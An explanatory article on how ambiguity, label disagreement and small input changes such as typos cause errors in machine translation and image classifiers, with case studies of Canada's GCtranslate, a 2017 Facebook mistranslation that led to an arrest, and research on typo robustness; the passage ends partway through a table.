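# Translation and image-recognition errors caused by ambiguity and small input differences

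## How translators and image classifiers choose an output, and where ambiguity enters

Machine translation systems turn text in one language into text in another, and image classifiers assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Both learn from examples, called training data, rather than from rules written by engineers. A translator's training data is usually a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. A classifier's is a set of pictures, each with a label that gives the correct answer, such as "laptop". Both kinds of system make errors that seem baffling. A translated sentence may have a meaning its writer never intended, or the class of a photograph may change after an edit that no viewer would notice. Many of these errors occur because similar inputs had different answers in the training data, or because the input itself fits more than one answer,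 and the system still returns the answer with the highest score.

Companies rarely publish the training data of the systems they sell, so outsiders can usually only infer why a public failure happened. Proof of how such errors arise has to come from experiments on open data and from the arithmetic used to score and choose outputs.

### From an input to a choice

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers and computes a score for each class on its list. The simplest design, described in the *Softmax Regression* section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products, using a separate set of weights for each class. Modern networks usually end with this step, after many other layers of computation. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each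 score and dividing each result by the sum of all of them. In the textbook's example, the scores are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, which give probabilities of 21%, 69% and 10%. The classifier returns the class with the highest score, in this case chicken. The difference between two scores equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the gap of 1.2 between chicken and cat makes chicken about 3.3 times as probable as cat.

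A translator cannot list and score every possible sentence, so it builds its output piece by piece. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) studied dedicated translators, which are trained only to translate, using a parallel corpus. The models had a vocabulary of about 40,000 words and word fragments. At each step, the network scores every item in the vocabulary based on the source sentence and the words it has already produced, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities at each step. To find a probable sentence, the system uses beam search, which keeps only the best few partial translations at each step (five in the paper's standard setting) and returns the best complete one.

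Most sentences have many good translations, so a model tends to give each one a low probability. Ott and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 translations per sentence from their English–French model, and together these covered only 24.9% of the total probability. A low probability for the chosen translation therefore doesn't by itself mean the translation is bad.

A large language model (LLM), a model that learns to predict the next piece of text, also translates step by step. Given the source sentence and an instruction to translate it, the model continues the text. The AI company Cohere says in *North Small Translate* (2026) that machine translation has almost fully moved to LLMs. Some developers generate several translations and then choose among them. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had each of two commercial LLMs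 translate every text eight times, revising its previous attempt each time after the first. An LLM acting as judge then compared the candidates in pairs, and the one with the best record of wins over losses was selected. Even a careful procedure like this often picks a translation other than the one people rate highest. In trials on older translations, the judge's first choice among eight candidates matched the human raters' favourite 36.0% of the time for English–Russian and 20.2% for English–Chinese, compared with 12.5% expected from a random pick.

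### Why the scores follow the proportions in the data

Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the answer in the data. It is 0.37 if that probability was 0.69, and 2.30 if it was 0.10. Confident mistakes therefore produce a very large loss, which affects what the model learns from ambiguous training data, where similar inputs have different answers.

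Take 100 near-identical photographs of the same sort of device. Annotators labelled 55 of them "monitor" and 45 "screen", and nothing in the pictures explains the difference. If the model gives "monitor" a probability p and "screen" the remainder, its average loss over the 100 pictures is

L(p) = −0.55 ln p − 0.45 ln(1 − p).

The slope of this curve is zero where 0.55/p equals 0.45/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.55 and a loss of 0.688. A model that answered "monitor" with 99% confidence would have a loss of about 2.08, three times as high. During training, each "monitor" picture pushes the score for "monitor" up in proportion to 1 − p, and each "screen" picture pushes it down in proportion to p. At p = 0.55, the 55 upward pushes of 0.45 balance the 45 downward pushes of 0.55, and the score stops moving.

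The model has then learned probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, which match the label frequencies. But a classifier returns only the top class, so it outputs "monitor" for all 100 pictures. On a test set with the same mix of labels, its error rate is 45%, even though it identified the object correctly in every picture. No other way of choosing would do better. Picking at random, "monitor" 55% of the time and "screen" 45%, would disagree with the label in 49.5% of cases.

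Ott and colleagues tested a translation version of this example. They chose ten words in the training data, replaced each occurrence with one of two substitutes in proportions they controlled, and trained a new model on the altered text. When they drew translations at random from the model's probabilities, the two substitutes appeared at nearly the same rates as in the data. When they used beam search, the more common substitute appeared more often than it did in the data. The model's probabilities were about right, so the imbalance came from beam search. In the unaltered English–French training set, one sentence about a president cutting off a speaker occurs almost 800 times, with 36 different French translations, and the model's probabilities for those translations were also close to their actual frequencies.

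The mathematical guarantee, however, applies to the best possible predictor on unlimited data, and *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) points out that the model training actually finds may be far from it. The 100 photographs are also only nearly identical, so a large enough network may find accidental differences, such as a speck of dust or a slightly different crop, that happen to separate the "monitor" pictures from the "screen" pictures. Cross-entropy then keeps falling as the probabilities move towards 0 and 1, and the model becomes confident about a distinction that does not exist and would label a new photograph based on details like the dust.

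An LLM translator's probabilities match the proportions in its training text even less closely. Cohere's model first learns by imitating examples, then goes through stages that reward outputs that people or an LLM judge would prefer. Those later stages can shift the probabilities away from the frequencies in the text, so the monitor example describes a classifier or a dedicated translator better than it describes a finished chatbot.

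### The margin

The margin is the gap between the scores of the chosen answer and the runner-up. Dive into Deep Learning measures it from the correct class instead, which requires knowing the correct class. Because score differences are logarithms of probability ratios, the margin in the monitor example is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If annotators had split 99 to 1, it would be ln(99/1), or about 4.6.

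Suppose a small change to the picture, such as a bit more glare, moves the difference between the two scores by 0.3 in favour of "screen". The margin of 0.2 becomes −0.1 and the answer flips, though the probability of "monitor" has only fallen from 55% to about 48%. In the 99-to-1 case, the same shift leaves a margin of 4.3 and a probability of nearly 99%. A user who sees only the answers would find the first system erratic and the second reliable, even though the scores shifted by the same amount in both.

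A wide margin does not guarantee a stable answer, however, because the margin is a difference between scores, and the weights determine how far the scores move when the picture changes. Doubling all the weights of a simple classifier doubles every margin but leaves the boundary between the classes in place, so the same edit would still flip the answer. Margins are therefore useful for comparing inputs within one model but much less useful for comparing models.

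In translation, a narrow margin between the top two choices matters only when they differ in meaning. If two synonyms score almost equally, switching between them doesn't change the meaning, but it can still change much of the sentence, since each word depends on the words before it. Ott and colleagues show an English question about an election that their model translated into French sometimes with *élection*, a feminine noun, and sometimes with *choix*, a masculine one, and the gender of later words changed to match. Both translations were valid. If the two nouns had meant different things and the model had chosen the wrong one, the rest of the sentence would have matched it just as smoothly.

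LLM judges show the same sensitivity to irrelevant differences, such as the order in which they see two translations. Wu and colleagues presented each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the judge they eventually used gave conflicting verdicts for 13.5% of the English–Chinese pairs, which they attributed to a bias towards one position. Such a bias can change a verdict only when the two candidates' scores are already close, which is why they counted both orders.

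### Where the ambiguity comes from, and whether more data helps

A model's scores can be split between two answers because of the input, the training data, or the rarity of the correct reading. The scores may look alike in all three cases, but each cause needs a different remedy.

An ambiguous input has more than one possible reading given the available information. "My cousin has arrived" leaves open whether the cousin is a man or a woman, but a French translator has to choose between *cousin* and *cousine*. Ott and colleagues list gender, tense and number among the details that a source sentence often lacks and a more inflected language requires. Collecting more examples of the same sentence does not help because, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes, even infinite data on such an input would only supply more mixed answers. More information about the particular input does help,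 such as a previous sentence that calls the cousin "she". Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, make the general point that uncertainty counts as irreducible only while the problem setting stays fixed. Adding features to the input can remove it, but makes the model harder to fit and increases the number of examples it needs.

In the monitor case, the picture is clear and the training data are at fault. Here too, more labels from the same annotators would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the errors. With 100 pictures drawn at random, the share labelled "monitor" is uncertain by about five percentage points either way, so even which label is more common could be due to chance. With 10,000, the uncertainty falls to half a point, but the classifier still disagrees with nearly half the labels. A rule that tells annotators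 when to write "monitor" and when to write "screen" would help, as would a test that accepts both. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) likewise argues that disagreement stemming from annotators' guidelines looks like an irreducible property of the data, but that better guidelines can reduce it. ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, contains real disputes of this sort.

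Annotators also make plain mistakes, known as label noise. If one label in ten is wrong at random, the right answer keeps its majority, and a larger dataset makes that majority easier to detect. But a larger dataset doesn't help when annotators mislabel the same kind of picture in the same way every time, because it contains more of the same mistake.

More data helps most when the right reading is rare. Suppose a parallel corpus mentions cranes mostly on building sites. A human reader knows that the crane in "The crane laid two eggs" is a bird, but a translation model trained on few sentences about birds may not have learned that "eggs" rules out the machine, and may choose the wrong meaning. More sentences about birds would teach it. Ott and colleagues found some evidence for this when they compared two models, one trained on roughly 100 times as much data as the other. Both produced very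 rare words too seldom, but the shortfall was nearly 1.5% for the model with less data and 0.4% for the one with more. The two models translated into different languages, so the amount of data may not account for all of the gap.

The extra data has to contain the rare reading, though. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with an extreme construction. All the training examples come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, but the question is about another region, where a single hidden fact fixes the label. Adding examples from the first region, however many, leaves the uncertainty unchanged, while one example from the second removes it. In a milder version, a small fraction of the training examples comes from the second region. If that fraction is one in 10,000, a few hundred more examples barely reduce the uncertainty. For the translator, another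 million sentences from building sites would help less than a short book about wetlands.

If the whole sentence is "I saw a crane", the input is ambiguous again. A 99% probability that the writer means the lifting machine may be a fair estimate, but the system will still mistranslate the sentence every time the writer means the bird.

### Misreading and fabrication

A misreading is an error in which the output is based on the input but gives it the wrong sense or class. For example, a translator misreads a sentence about a crane laying eggs if it translates "crane" as the construction machine.

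A fabrication is an output that asserts something neither the input nor the facts support. If a shop closes at six, a translator that turns "The shop opens at nine" into the French for "The shop opens at nine and closes at five" has fabricated the closing time. Many writers call this "hallucination", a word they also use for other errors.

The 45 errors in the monitor example don't fit either definition well. "Monitor" is a reasonable name for the object in the picture, and it counts as an error only because the label is different.

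Translation evaluators already count errors in roughly these two categories. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), the Tencent Hunyuan Team examined 5,000 outputs of its previous translation model and reported that 56.0% contained at least one accuracy problem, while 21.2% contained omissions or additions. With the new model, the share of outputs with mistranslations fell by 43% and the share with omissions or additions fell by 74%. These are the developer's own figures, and its scoring relies on LLM judges. They suggest that the same changes to a model can affect the two kinds of error differently, but the second count only roughly measures fabrication because it includes omissions.

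## Words with two meanings: the Canadian government's translation tool

GCtranslate is an AI tool that Canadian public servants use to translate documents between English and French. The Translation Bureau, the federal service that provides departments with translators and interpreters, built it and released it within its parent department in June 2025, according to the Bureau's slide presentation *GCtranslate*. Seven departments and agencies then tested it. The Government of Canada announced in *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026) that it had begun extending the tool to the whole public service on 30 April 2026 and would finish by March 2027.

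The Bureau trained GCtranslate on its own archive of bilingual texts, which contains the government's vocabulary and the work of professional translators. *Government of Canada Launches GCtranslate*, an article in the trade publication Slator, puts the archive at 8 billion words. The Quebec radio station 98.5 FM reported that the tool still produced many bizarre errors in its first six months of use by public servants. The station gave two examples, which it credited to a press investigation by an unnamed outlet. GCtranslate had turned "Buy Canadian Policy" into *Acheter une politique canadienne*, "to buy a Canadian policy", and "cum growth", short for cumulative growth, into *sperme croissance*, "semen growth".

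It is unclear which six months these were. The technology site MobileSyrup used the same phrase in *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) on 3 November, almost exactly six months after the wider rollout began. But some departments had been using the tool since 2025, and the errors may come from the trial. The government says it improved the translations before the wider rollout, so errors from the trial may no longer occur.

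Two examples are also weak evidence of how often the tool fails. By June 2026 public servants had used it to translate over 300 million words. At one absurd error per million words, it would have made over 300 such errors, so a newspaper could find many examples even if the tool rarely failed. The Bureau's slides report user satisfaction above 90%, but this doesn't measure accuracy, because a user who reads French poorly can be satisfied with a bad translation.

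### "Buy Canadian Policy"

The English phrase "Buy Canadian policy" can be read in two ways. In the intended reading, "Buy Canadian" describes the policy, as in "a policy of buying Canadian". In the other, "buy" is a verb and "Canadian policy" is its object. English words have few endings, so the words themselves don't show which reading is meant. Capital letters can help in the middle of a sentence, where they suggest a name, but in a heading every important word may be capitalized.

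A translator working into French has to choose between the two readings. A translation that keeps the intended structure might begin with *politique*, followed by *Acheter canadien* in quotation marks. GCtranslate's version begins with *Acheter*, an infinitive often used in French for instructions and headings. The translation could still have been right at that point, because *Acheter canadien* is good French for "Buy Canadian". The next word, *une*, commits it to the wrong reading, because an article after the verb introduces the thing to buy. The rest is grammatically correct, with the feminine adjective *canadienne* agreeing with *politique*.

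"Policy" can mean a government's course of action, which is *politique* in French, or an insurance contract, which is *police*. People buy only the second kind. GCtranslate correctly chose *politique* but put it into a sentence structure that makes sense only with *police*.

A little more text would have shown that "Buy" was part of a name and not a command. In "The Buy Canadian Policy applies to this contract", the word "the" rules out a command, and only the full name can be the subject of "applies". 98.5 FM quoted the phrase without its surrounding sentence, so the tool may have mistranslated it despite having this context, or it may have received only a title.

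The training texts may not have included the name "Buy Canadian Policy". If the policy was announced after the Bureau collected its texts, the name would be missing however large the archive was, and the model would have to translate it from similar phrases, some of which would mislead it. "Buy Canadian Steel" has the same form, but there "Canadian" describes the steel to be bought, while in the policy's name "Buy Canadian" describes the policy. A model trained on many phrases like the steel example and few like the policy's name will tend to apply the more common structure to both. The government plans to retrain GCtranslate periodically, partly to keep its vocabulary up to date, which would help with new names once professional translations of them exist.

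French legal documents produce a similar error in the opposite direction. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (2026), from the Swedish business site Realtid, relays a BBC interview with Ariella Baltié, a legal translator who had checked an AI translation. The source used the formula *Madame X, épouse Y*, which identifies Mrs X as the wife of Y, but the AI translation said that X was marrying Y. *Épouse* is both the noun "wife" and a form of the verb "to marry", and the comma is the main clue to which one the writer means. Without the comma, the phrase means "Mrs X marries Y".

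### "Cum growth" and the pull of the common meaning

The second error involves the word "cum", which can be short for "cumulative", mean "with" in phrases such as "kitchen-cum-dining room" (from the Latin preposition), or be slang for semen. Next to "growth", especially in a financial table, it very likely means "cumulative", so the natural French translation is *croissance cumulée*. Leaving the abbreviation unchanged would also have worked reasonably well, because *cumulée* starts with the same three letters.

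GCtranslate's output is also poor French. "The growth of semen" would be *croissance du sperme*, with the nouns in the other order and a preposition between them. *Sperme croissance* keeps the English order and has no preposition, which suggests that the tool translated the phrase almost word by word, perhaps because it was given an isolated fragment, such as a column heading.

The slang meaning is surprising in a tool built for government work. Parks Canada, in *Discover GCtranslate* (2026), told its staff that the Bureau had trained the tool exclusively on its own content. If that describes all of the training, the archive must contain enough uses of the word in its sexual sense for the model to learn it, possibly in court or police documents. Or the Bureau may have started with a model already trained on general text, in which case "exclusively" describes only the later training. The government's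 description doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The archive's size offers limited protection. A phrase that occurs once per billion words would appear about eight times in 8 billion words, or about four times if the total includes both languages. Professional writers may also spell out "cumulative" in documents they send for translation, while public servants who paste in a working spreadsheet may not. The tool would then receive rougher text than the Bureau's translators usually handled.

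Suppose that, leaving aside the Latin preposition, "cum" is an abbreviation of "cumulative" in one of every 20 uses in the training data and slang in the other 19. Before considering the next word, the odds of the abbreviation are 1 to 19. If "growth" is 200 times as likely to follow the abbreviation as the slang word, seeing it next raises those odds to 200 to 19, a probability of about 91%. A model that learned both proportions correctly would therefore choose the abbreviation.

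With only a handful of examples, the model may learn a much weaker connection between "growth" and the abbreviation. If it treats "growth" as only ten times as likely after the abbreviation, the odds of the abbreviation become 10 to 19, a probability of 34%. The model then chooses the slang meaning, even though the context points to the abbreviation. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a preference for the common meaning, which is sensible when a sentence offers no clues, becomes an error when the model gives too little weight to the clues that are there.

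Older translation systems made similar mistakes with abbreviations. The languagehat blog post *More on AI Translation* (2025) quotes Victoria Livingstone, who used to proofread translations. She once received a brochure in which Google Translate had rendered "HIP's asthma program" into Spanish as *asma de la cadera*, "asthma of the hip". HIP stood for Health Insurance Plan. When she recently gave ChatGPT the phrase without the rest of the brochure, it correctly returned *el programa de asma de HIP*. This is only one phrase, and copying HIP as a name would give the correct translation even if the model had not linked it to Health Insurance Plan.

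GCtranslate's two errors are harder to excuse than some earlier complaints about the Bureau's technology because they involved a policy name and an abbreviation for cumulative growth, the sort of terms public servants write. After journalists mocked how Portage, an earlier translation system, handled "it's raining cats and dogs", a witness at a Canadian House of Commons committee hearing called the example irrelevant because nobody in the public service uses that expression.

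Both errors are misreadings. Every French word with a meaning of its own corresponds to an English word in the source, and *une* is there because French grammar requires an article. The tool added no facts, although a reader who saw only the French might conclude that it had.

### Testing word meanings

People tend to share funny translation errors, so measuring the problem requires sentences chosen in advance. Federico Martelli and colleagues built such a test, DiBiMT, and in 2025 published an extended version in the journal *Computational Linguistics* that covers translation from English into eight languages. Each item is an English sentence containing an ambiguous word. Human annotators list good and bad translations of the word in that context, and the test checks which list includes the system's choice. The bad translations express other meanings of the word, so the errors also show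 whether a system tends to choose the common meaning.

Martelli and colleagues found that both commercial and non-commercial systems still struggled with ambiguous words, particularly those used in one of their rarer meanings. They also found that standard evaluation methods were a poor guide to how well a system handles such words. For example, if a method compares a translation word by word with a human one, and a 20-word sentence matches except for one noun, the overlap is 95% whether that noun is a harmless synonym or the name of a building machine where the original meant a bird.

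A test that uses lists of good and bad translations depends on what somebody decided to put on them. In Baltié's legal document, the AI translation had rendered *le demandeur*, the person who brings a lawsuit, as "the requester". An English lawyer might write "claimant" and an American one "plaintiff". A test that accepted only "plaintiff" would count "claimant" as an error because of a fault in the list, as happened with the "monitor" and "screen" labels. "Requester", however, is a mistranslation. The French verb *demander* does mean "to request", but a lawyer wouldn't call a party to a lawsuit a "requester".

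Reviewers of AI translations may have to find a few errors of meaning among many minor ones. Realtid also describes a study by John Zimmerman, founder of the Open Knowledge Association, a Swiss non-profit that uses AI to help translate Wikipedia articles. The study covered 119 articles, ten language pairs and 1,068 hours of translation. The translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text before publication, and three out of four corrections fixed errors that the AI had introduced. Only 5–6% of the errors changed the meaning of the original. Zimmerman, whose organisation depends on AI translation, concluded that it could not publish the texts without review.

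### When the source leaves gender open

Gender produces the same kind of choice even when no word looks ambiguous. In the essay that languagehat quotes, Livingstone retells an example from the literary translator Daniel Hahn, the French question *T'es fatigué, toi?* Translating it as "Are you tired?" loses two details. The ending of *fatigué* shows that the speaker is addressing a man or a boy, and *toi* is informal, which matters in the text Hahn was translating because the characters had earlier spoken to each other more formally.

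Translating "Are you tired?" into French means putting such details back. French has an informal and a formal "you", the formal one also serves for groups, and the adjective changes with gender and number:

| Person or people addressed | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|
| One person, informal | *Es-tu fatigué ?* | *Es-tu fatiguée ?* |
| One person, formal | *Êtes-vous fatigué ?* | *Êtes-vous fatiguée ?* |
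| Several people | *Êtes-vous fatigués ?* | *Êtes-vous fatiguées ?* |

A parallel corpus can pair the same English question with all six translations. Each may have been right in its original context, but a model trained on the question without that context has six answers for the same input.

Suppose the tool has narrowed the choice to the formal singular, and 70% of such questions in the training data address men. If it always returns the most probable translation, it will use the masculine every time. If the people it addresses have the same mix, it will be wrong for every woman and no men. Its 30% error rate would still be the lowest possible overall. Choosing at random in proportion to the data would spread the errors over both groups but raise the total to 42%.

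A translator can sometimes avoid the choice. "Are you eligible?" can become *Êtes-vous admissible ?*, because *admissible* has the same form for men and women. "You are registered" would normally require *inscrit* or *inscrite*, but in *Votre inscription est confirmée*, "Your registration is confirmed", the adjective agrees with the registration instead of the person. This works well in official letters, but it wouldn't work in Hahn's text, where readers learn from the form of address how the relationship has changed.

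### Noticing that there is a choice

Human and machine translators can ask about an ambiguity or offer alternatives only if they detect it. François Yvon, a researcher at the French research agency CNRS, told the BBC, according to Realtid, that the real breakthrough would come when systems could also indicate when a translation was uncertain. He doubts that systems based on probabilities can become completely reliable, because a probable answer can still be wrong.

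A low probability isn't enough to identify an ambiguity, since good translations often have low probabilities too. The program could instead draw several translations at random and group them by meaning. Ten translations of "Are you tired?" would probably include both masculine and feminine forms, and the program could then ask the user who is being addressed. It wouldn't need to ask if the translations differed only in their synonyms.

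This check fails when the model has barely learned one of the meanings. If GCtranslate gives the abbreviation in "cum growth" almost no probability, all ten translations may contain *sperme*, and their agreement will look like confidence. A correct translation doesn't prove that a model detected an ambiguity either, because the model may have favoured the right meaning from the start, as one trained mainly on financial reports would with "cum growth".

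### Context, glossaries and review

More context helps by adding clues. In the invented example, "growth" alone gave the abbreviation a probability of 34%. Suppose the next column contains quarterly figures, and the tool has learned that such figures are five times as likely near the abbreviation as near the slang word. If the two clues are independent, the odds for the abbreviation rise from 10:19 to 50:19, a probability of 72%, and the tool chooses the abbreviation instead of the slang word. A system that translates each table cell separately would miss the second clue, so how the software divides a document can matter as much as the model's quality.

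A glossary, a list of required translations, works better for fixed names than for short ambiguous words. An entry for "Buy Canadian Policy" would supply the official French name wherever the full phrase appeared, and the Translation Bureau could add it on the day the government announced the policy, without retraining the tool. But a rule that always turned "cum" into *cumulé* would correct the growth table and mistranslate "summa cum laude". An entry for the whole phrase "cum growth" would be safer, but someone would have to anticipate the phrase. In *Using new language technologies and machine translation*, the Bureau had already identified unfamiliar specialised vocabulary and terminology preferences as weaknesses of general online tools. Training on the Bureau's own texts was meant to reduce both.

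Showing alternative translations leaves the choice to the user. This can work well for gender, because the writer of a letter usually knows who will receive it. Two French versions of "Buy Canadian Policy" would help only if the user could tell them apart or the tool explained the difference in English.

The remaining safeguard is review by a person who knows both languages. The Office of the Chief Information Officer of Canada, in its *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*, tells departments to use the tool by default for routine internal translation. A professional translator must review high-impact texts, such as those for the public or for ministers. The notice strongly recommends reviewing everything else but doesn't require it. The Translation Bureau, in *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes*, asks writers to consider beforehand whether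 an error could harm someone's reputation, health or legal rights, and to involve a professional if it could. But writers judge that risk from the source text, where a table of growth figures looks harmless.

Reviewers can also spot conspicuous errors like *sperme croissance* more easily than fluent ones. Carol Bereuter, a medical translator whom the BBC also interviewed, had seen an AI translation that changed the Greek letter μ ("micro") to "milli", making the dose a thousand times too high in a sentence that read naturally. She thinks such errors have become harder to find as AI translations have become more fluent.

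The Canadian Press reported in *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026) that the Bureau plans to shrink by 339 employees over five years by not replacing people who leave. The Bureau cited lower demand as departments turn to free online translators and AI tools. A spokesperson said that the final number would depend on demand and that the Bureau would keep enough staff for high-quality work. The union, which criticised the plan, says over 90% of federal translations go from English to French, so French speakers are affected most when quality falls. Both reported errors were in that direction. Kelly Burke, the official languages commissioner, accepts that AI can be useful for translation but wants a qualified professional involved to prevent errors.

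## A greeting translated as a threat: errors from a one-letter difference

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a mistranslated Facebook post. Nobody who could read Arabic had checked the translation. On 15 October he had posted a photograph from the building site where he worked in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*, describes him smiling beside a bulldozer with a cup of coffee and a cigarette. The caption was a greeting in Arabic. Facebook's automatic translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017), the report most later accounts rely on.

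Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the officers took the picture and the translation together as a threat. They arrested the man on suspicion of incitement, realised their mistake while questioning him and released him after a few hours.

A police spokeswoman confirmed the arrest and the release to Magid's newspaper, The Times of Israel. Haaretz reported that the police also confirmed the mistranslation, but an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), said they would neither confirm nor deny the details. Necip Fazil Ayan, an engineering manager in Facebook's language technologies group, apologised to the man and his family and said the company's systems had "made an error last week that misinterpreted what this individual posted". He gave no cause in the statement, which is quoted in a report in the AI Incident Database.

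### One word and its neighbours

Most of the evidence about the cause comes from readers' comments on a linguistics blog, under Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017). Working from a picture of the post, a reader called Lameen identified the caption as a single word, short for a colloquial blessing that means "may God give them a good morning". Arabic attaches pronouns to the verb and usually omits short vowels, so six letters are enough for "he", the verb and "them". Other readers suggested two words that the system might have confused with it:

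| Arabic word | Letters | Meaning | Difference from the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| يصبحهم | y-ṣ-b-ḥ-h-m | "may He give them a (good) morning" | the word in the post |
| يذبحهم | y-dh-b-ḥ-h-m | "he will slaughter them" | *dh* instead of *ṣ* |
| يصبهم | y-ṣ-b-h-m | "hurt them", in some contexts | no *ḥ* |

"Slaughter" is a stronger word than the "hurt" that Facebook displayed, which makes the last word in the table a better match.

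Lameen considered another explanation, in which no letters were confused. Some dictionaries list a rare sense of the greeting verb, "to attack by morning". The error would then resemble "cum growth", except that here the system used the rare meaning. Lameen found that hard to believe, since no ordinary speaker uses the word that way. But another reader thought the greeting might be missing from the mostly formal Arabic that such systems learn from.

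Facebook has not confirmed any of these explanations, and its training data are not public. The output suggests a misreading rather than a fabrication, because "them" in both translations matches the last two letters of the Arabic word. But the Hebrew and English versions can't be counted as separate evidence, because systems often translate Arabic into Hebrew through English, in which case a single error would have produced both.

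Facebook's engineers knew that its users' language was difficult to translate. Alan Packer, an engineering director at the company, told Slator that posts were informal, regional and full of misspellings, most of them intentional. Facebook's *Transitioning entirely to neural machine translation* describes how its new system handled unknown words. The system left a placeholder in the translation, then looked up the original word in a list of word pairs drawn from the training data, so it could translate "tmrw" into the Spanish *mañana*. If the list paired the greeting with a bad translation, this step would have inserted the error.

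### How one letter changes the input

Many translation models receive text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common way to build that vocabulary, byte-pair encoding, starts with single letters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in the training data. The system then applies the same joins in the same order to new text.

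Suppose a tokenizer has learned six joins: i+n, in+g, o+r, m+or, n+ing and mor+ning. Applied to "morning", the first two make "ing", the next two make "mor", the fifth makes "ning" and the last makes the whole word one token. In the typo "mornign", *i* is followed by *g* instead of *n*, so "ing" never forms. The model receives five tokens: "mor", "n", "i", "g" and "n".

The token "morning" may have appeared in thousands of greetings in the model's training data, and this sequence of five tokens in none. The model has to rely on the surrounding words, such as "Good", and on the fragment "mor", which also begins "mortal" and "morgue". This weaker evidence tends to shrink the right answer's margin over a wrong one. Adding a letter to make "mourning" causes a different problem, because that word probably has its own token, so the model receives a familiar word that doesn't itself indicate a typo.

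A tokenizer could have split the man's greeting badly even though it contained no typo. If the full word was rare in the training data, the system might have divided it into *yṣbḥ* and *hm*. Read with different unwritten vowels, the first piece is the common formal verb "becomes". A Language Log reader found that Google translated the caption as "Become them", which fits such a split but doesn't prove it.

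### Experiments with typing errors

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) measured how spelling errors affect translation models in controlled tests. They used three kinds of model to translate TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. One read single letters, another (Nematus) read tokens made by byte-pair encoding, and the third built a representation of each word from its letters.

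The natural errors were real misspellings from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing. Every word with a collected misspelling was replaced with one, which changed about 40% of the words in the French and German tests and 51% in the Czech test. The synthetic errors were made by swapping letters, scrambling words or replacing one letter per word with its neighbour on the keyboard.

On clean German text, Nematus scored 34.22 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how much wording a translation shares with a human one. Its score fell to 10.68 with natural errors, to 3.39 with one pair of letters swapped in each longer word, and to 0.61 with one wrong keystroke in every word. The other two models also lost most of their scores. In a scrambled German sentence, Nematus translated *speilt*, a misspelling of *spielt* ("plays"), as "splashed" and copied most of the other words unchanged.

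These tests were harsh, since few people mistype every word. In *Rare but Severe Neural Machine Translation Errors Induced by Minimal Deletion*, Shi, Grissom and Trinh (2022) tested a much smaller change, the deletion of a single character. They trained models to translate between English and Chinese using United Nations documents, selected test sentences that the models translated well, and deleted each character in turn, leaving the rest of the sentence intact. When a translation's BLEU score fell below 10, they read it and counted the error as severe if they could not recover the original meaning.

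The English-to-Chinese model trained on one million sentence pairs made 18 severe errors in 14,722 deletions, or 0.12%. With ten million pairs, the rate was 0.11%, and every severe error involved copying English instead of translating it. From Chinese to English, the corresponding rates were 0.05% and 0.007%. In a very rare case, one deletion led to a translation about peacekeeping funds that was unrelated to the source.

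As with GCtranslate, low error rates can still produce many errors. In 2017 Facebook produced 4.5 billion translations a day. If one post in 1,000 were missing a letter and 0.12% of those posts caused a severe error, Facebook would have made 5,400 severe errors a day. Facebook used different models, so this only illustrates the scale.

The severe-error rates also exclude the kind of error most like the one in the arrest. When "Occupational health" became "Occupational heath", the model translated it as "occupational ethics". Shi and colleagues classed this as a changed word, which they did not automatically consider severe. Of the 96 low-scoring translations from the smaller English-to-Chinese model, 78 were of this type. The true number was probably higher, because one wrong word in a long sentence rarely lowers its BLEU score below 10.

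A basic cause of these errors is that the models were trained on mostly clean text, which gave little evidence of what misspelled words meant. Token splitting cannot explain the errors, because Shi and colleagues' models processed individual characters. Belinkov and Bisk's letter-by-letter model also failed on misspelled text, with its score on German falling from 29.97 to 2.96 when the text had keyboard errors.

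### Typos and dialects in newer models

LLMs learn from web text that contains many misspellings, which might make them less sensitive to typos. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, found that real spelling mistakes still lowered the scores of nine language models by an average of 2.3 to 4.3 percentage points across six languages. Their tests covered tasks such as recognising names and classifying requests, but not translation.

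*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did include translation in its tests of 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. It used simulated typos based on each language's keyboard. For one mid-sized Gemma model, the average translation score across four languages fell 16%, from 35.35 with one typo per ten words to 29.68 with seven per ten. The older Nematus system lost 98% of its German score when every word contained a keyboard error. The tests used different languages, scoring methods and amounts of noise, but the newer model clearly kept working on text with many errors.

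The losses varied by language. This table shows how much of its clean-text score each family lost with one typo per ten words, averaged over all the tasks and not just translation:

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | −2.0% (a gain) | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
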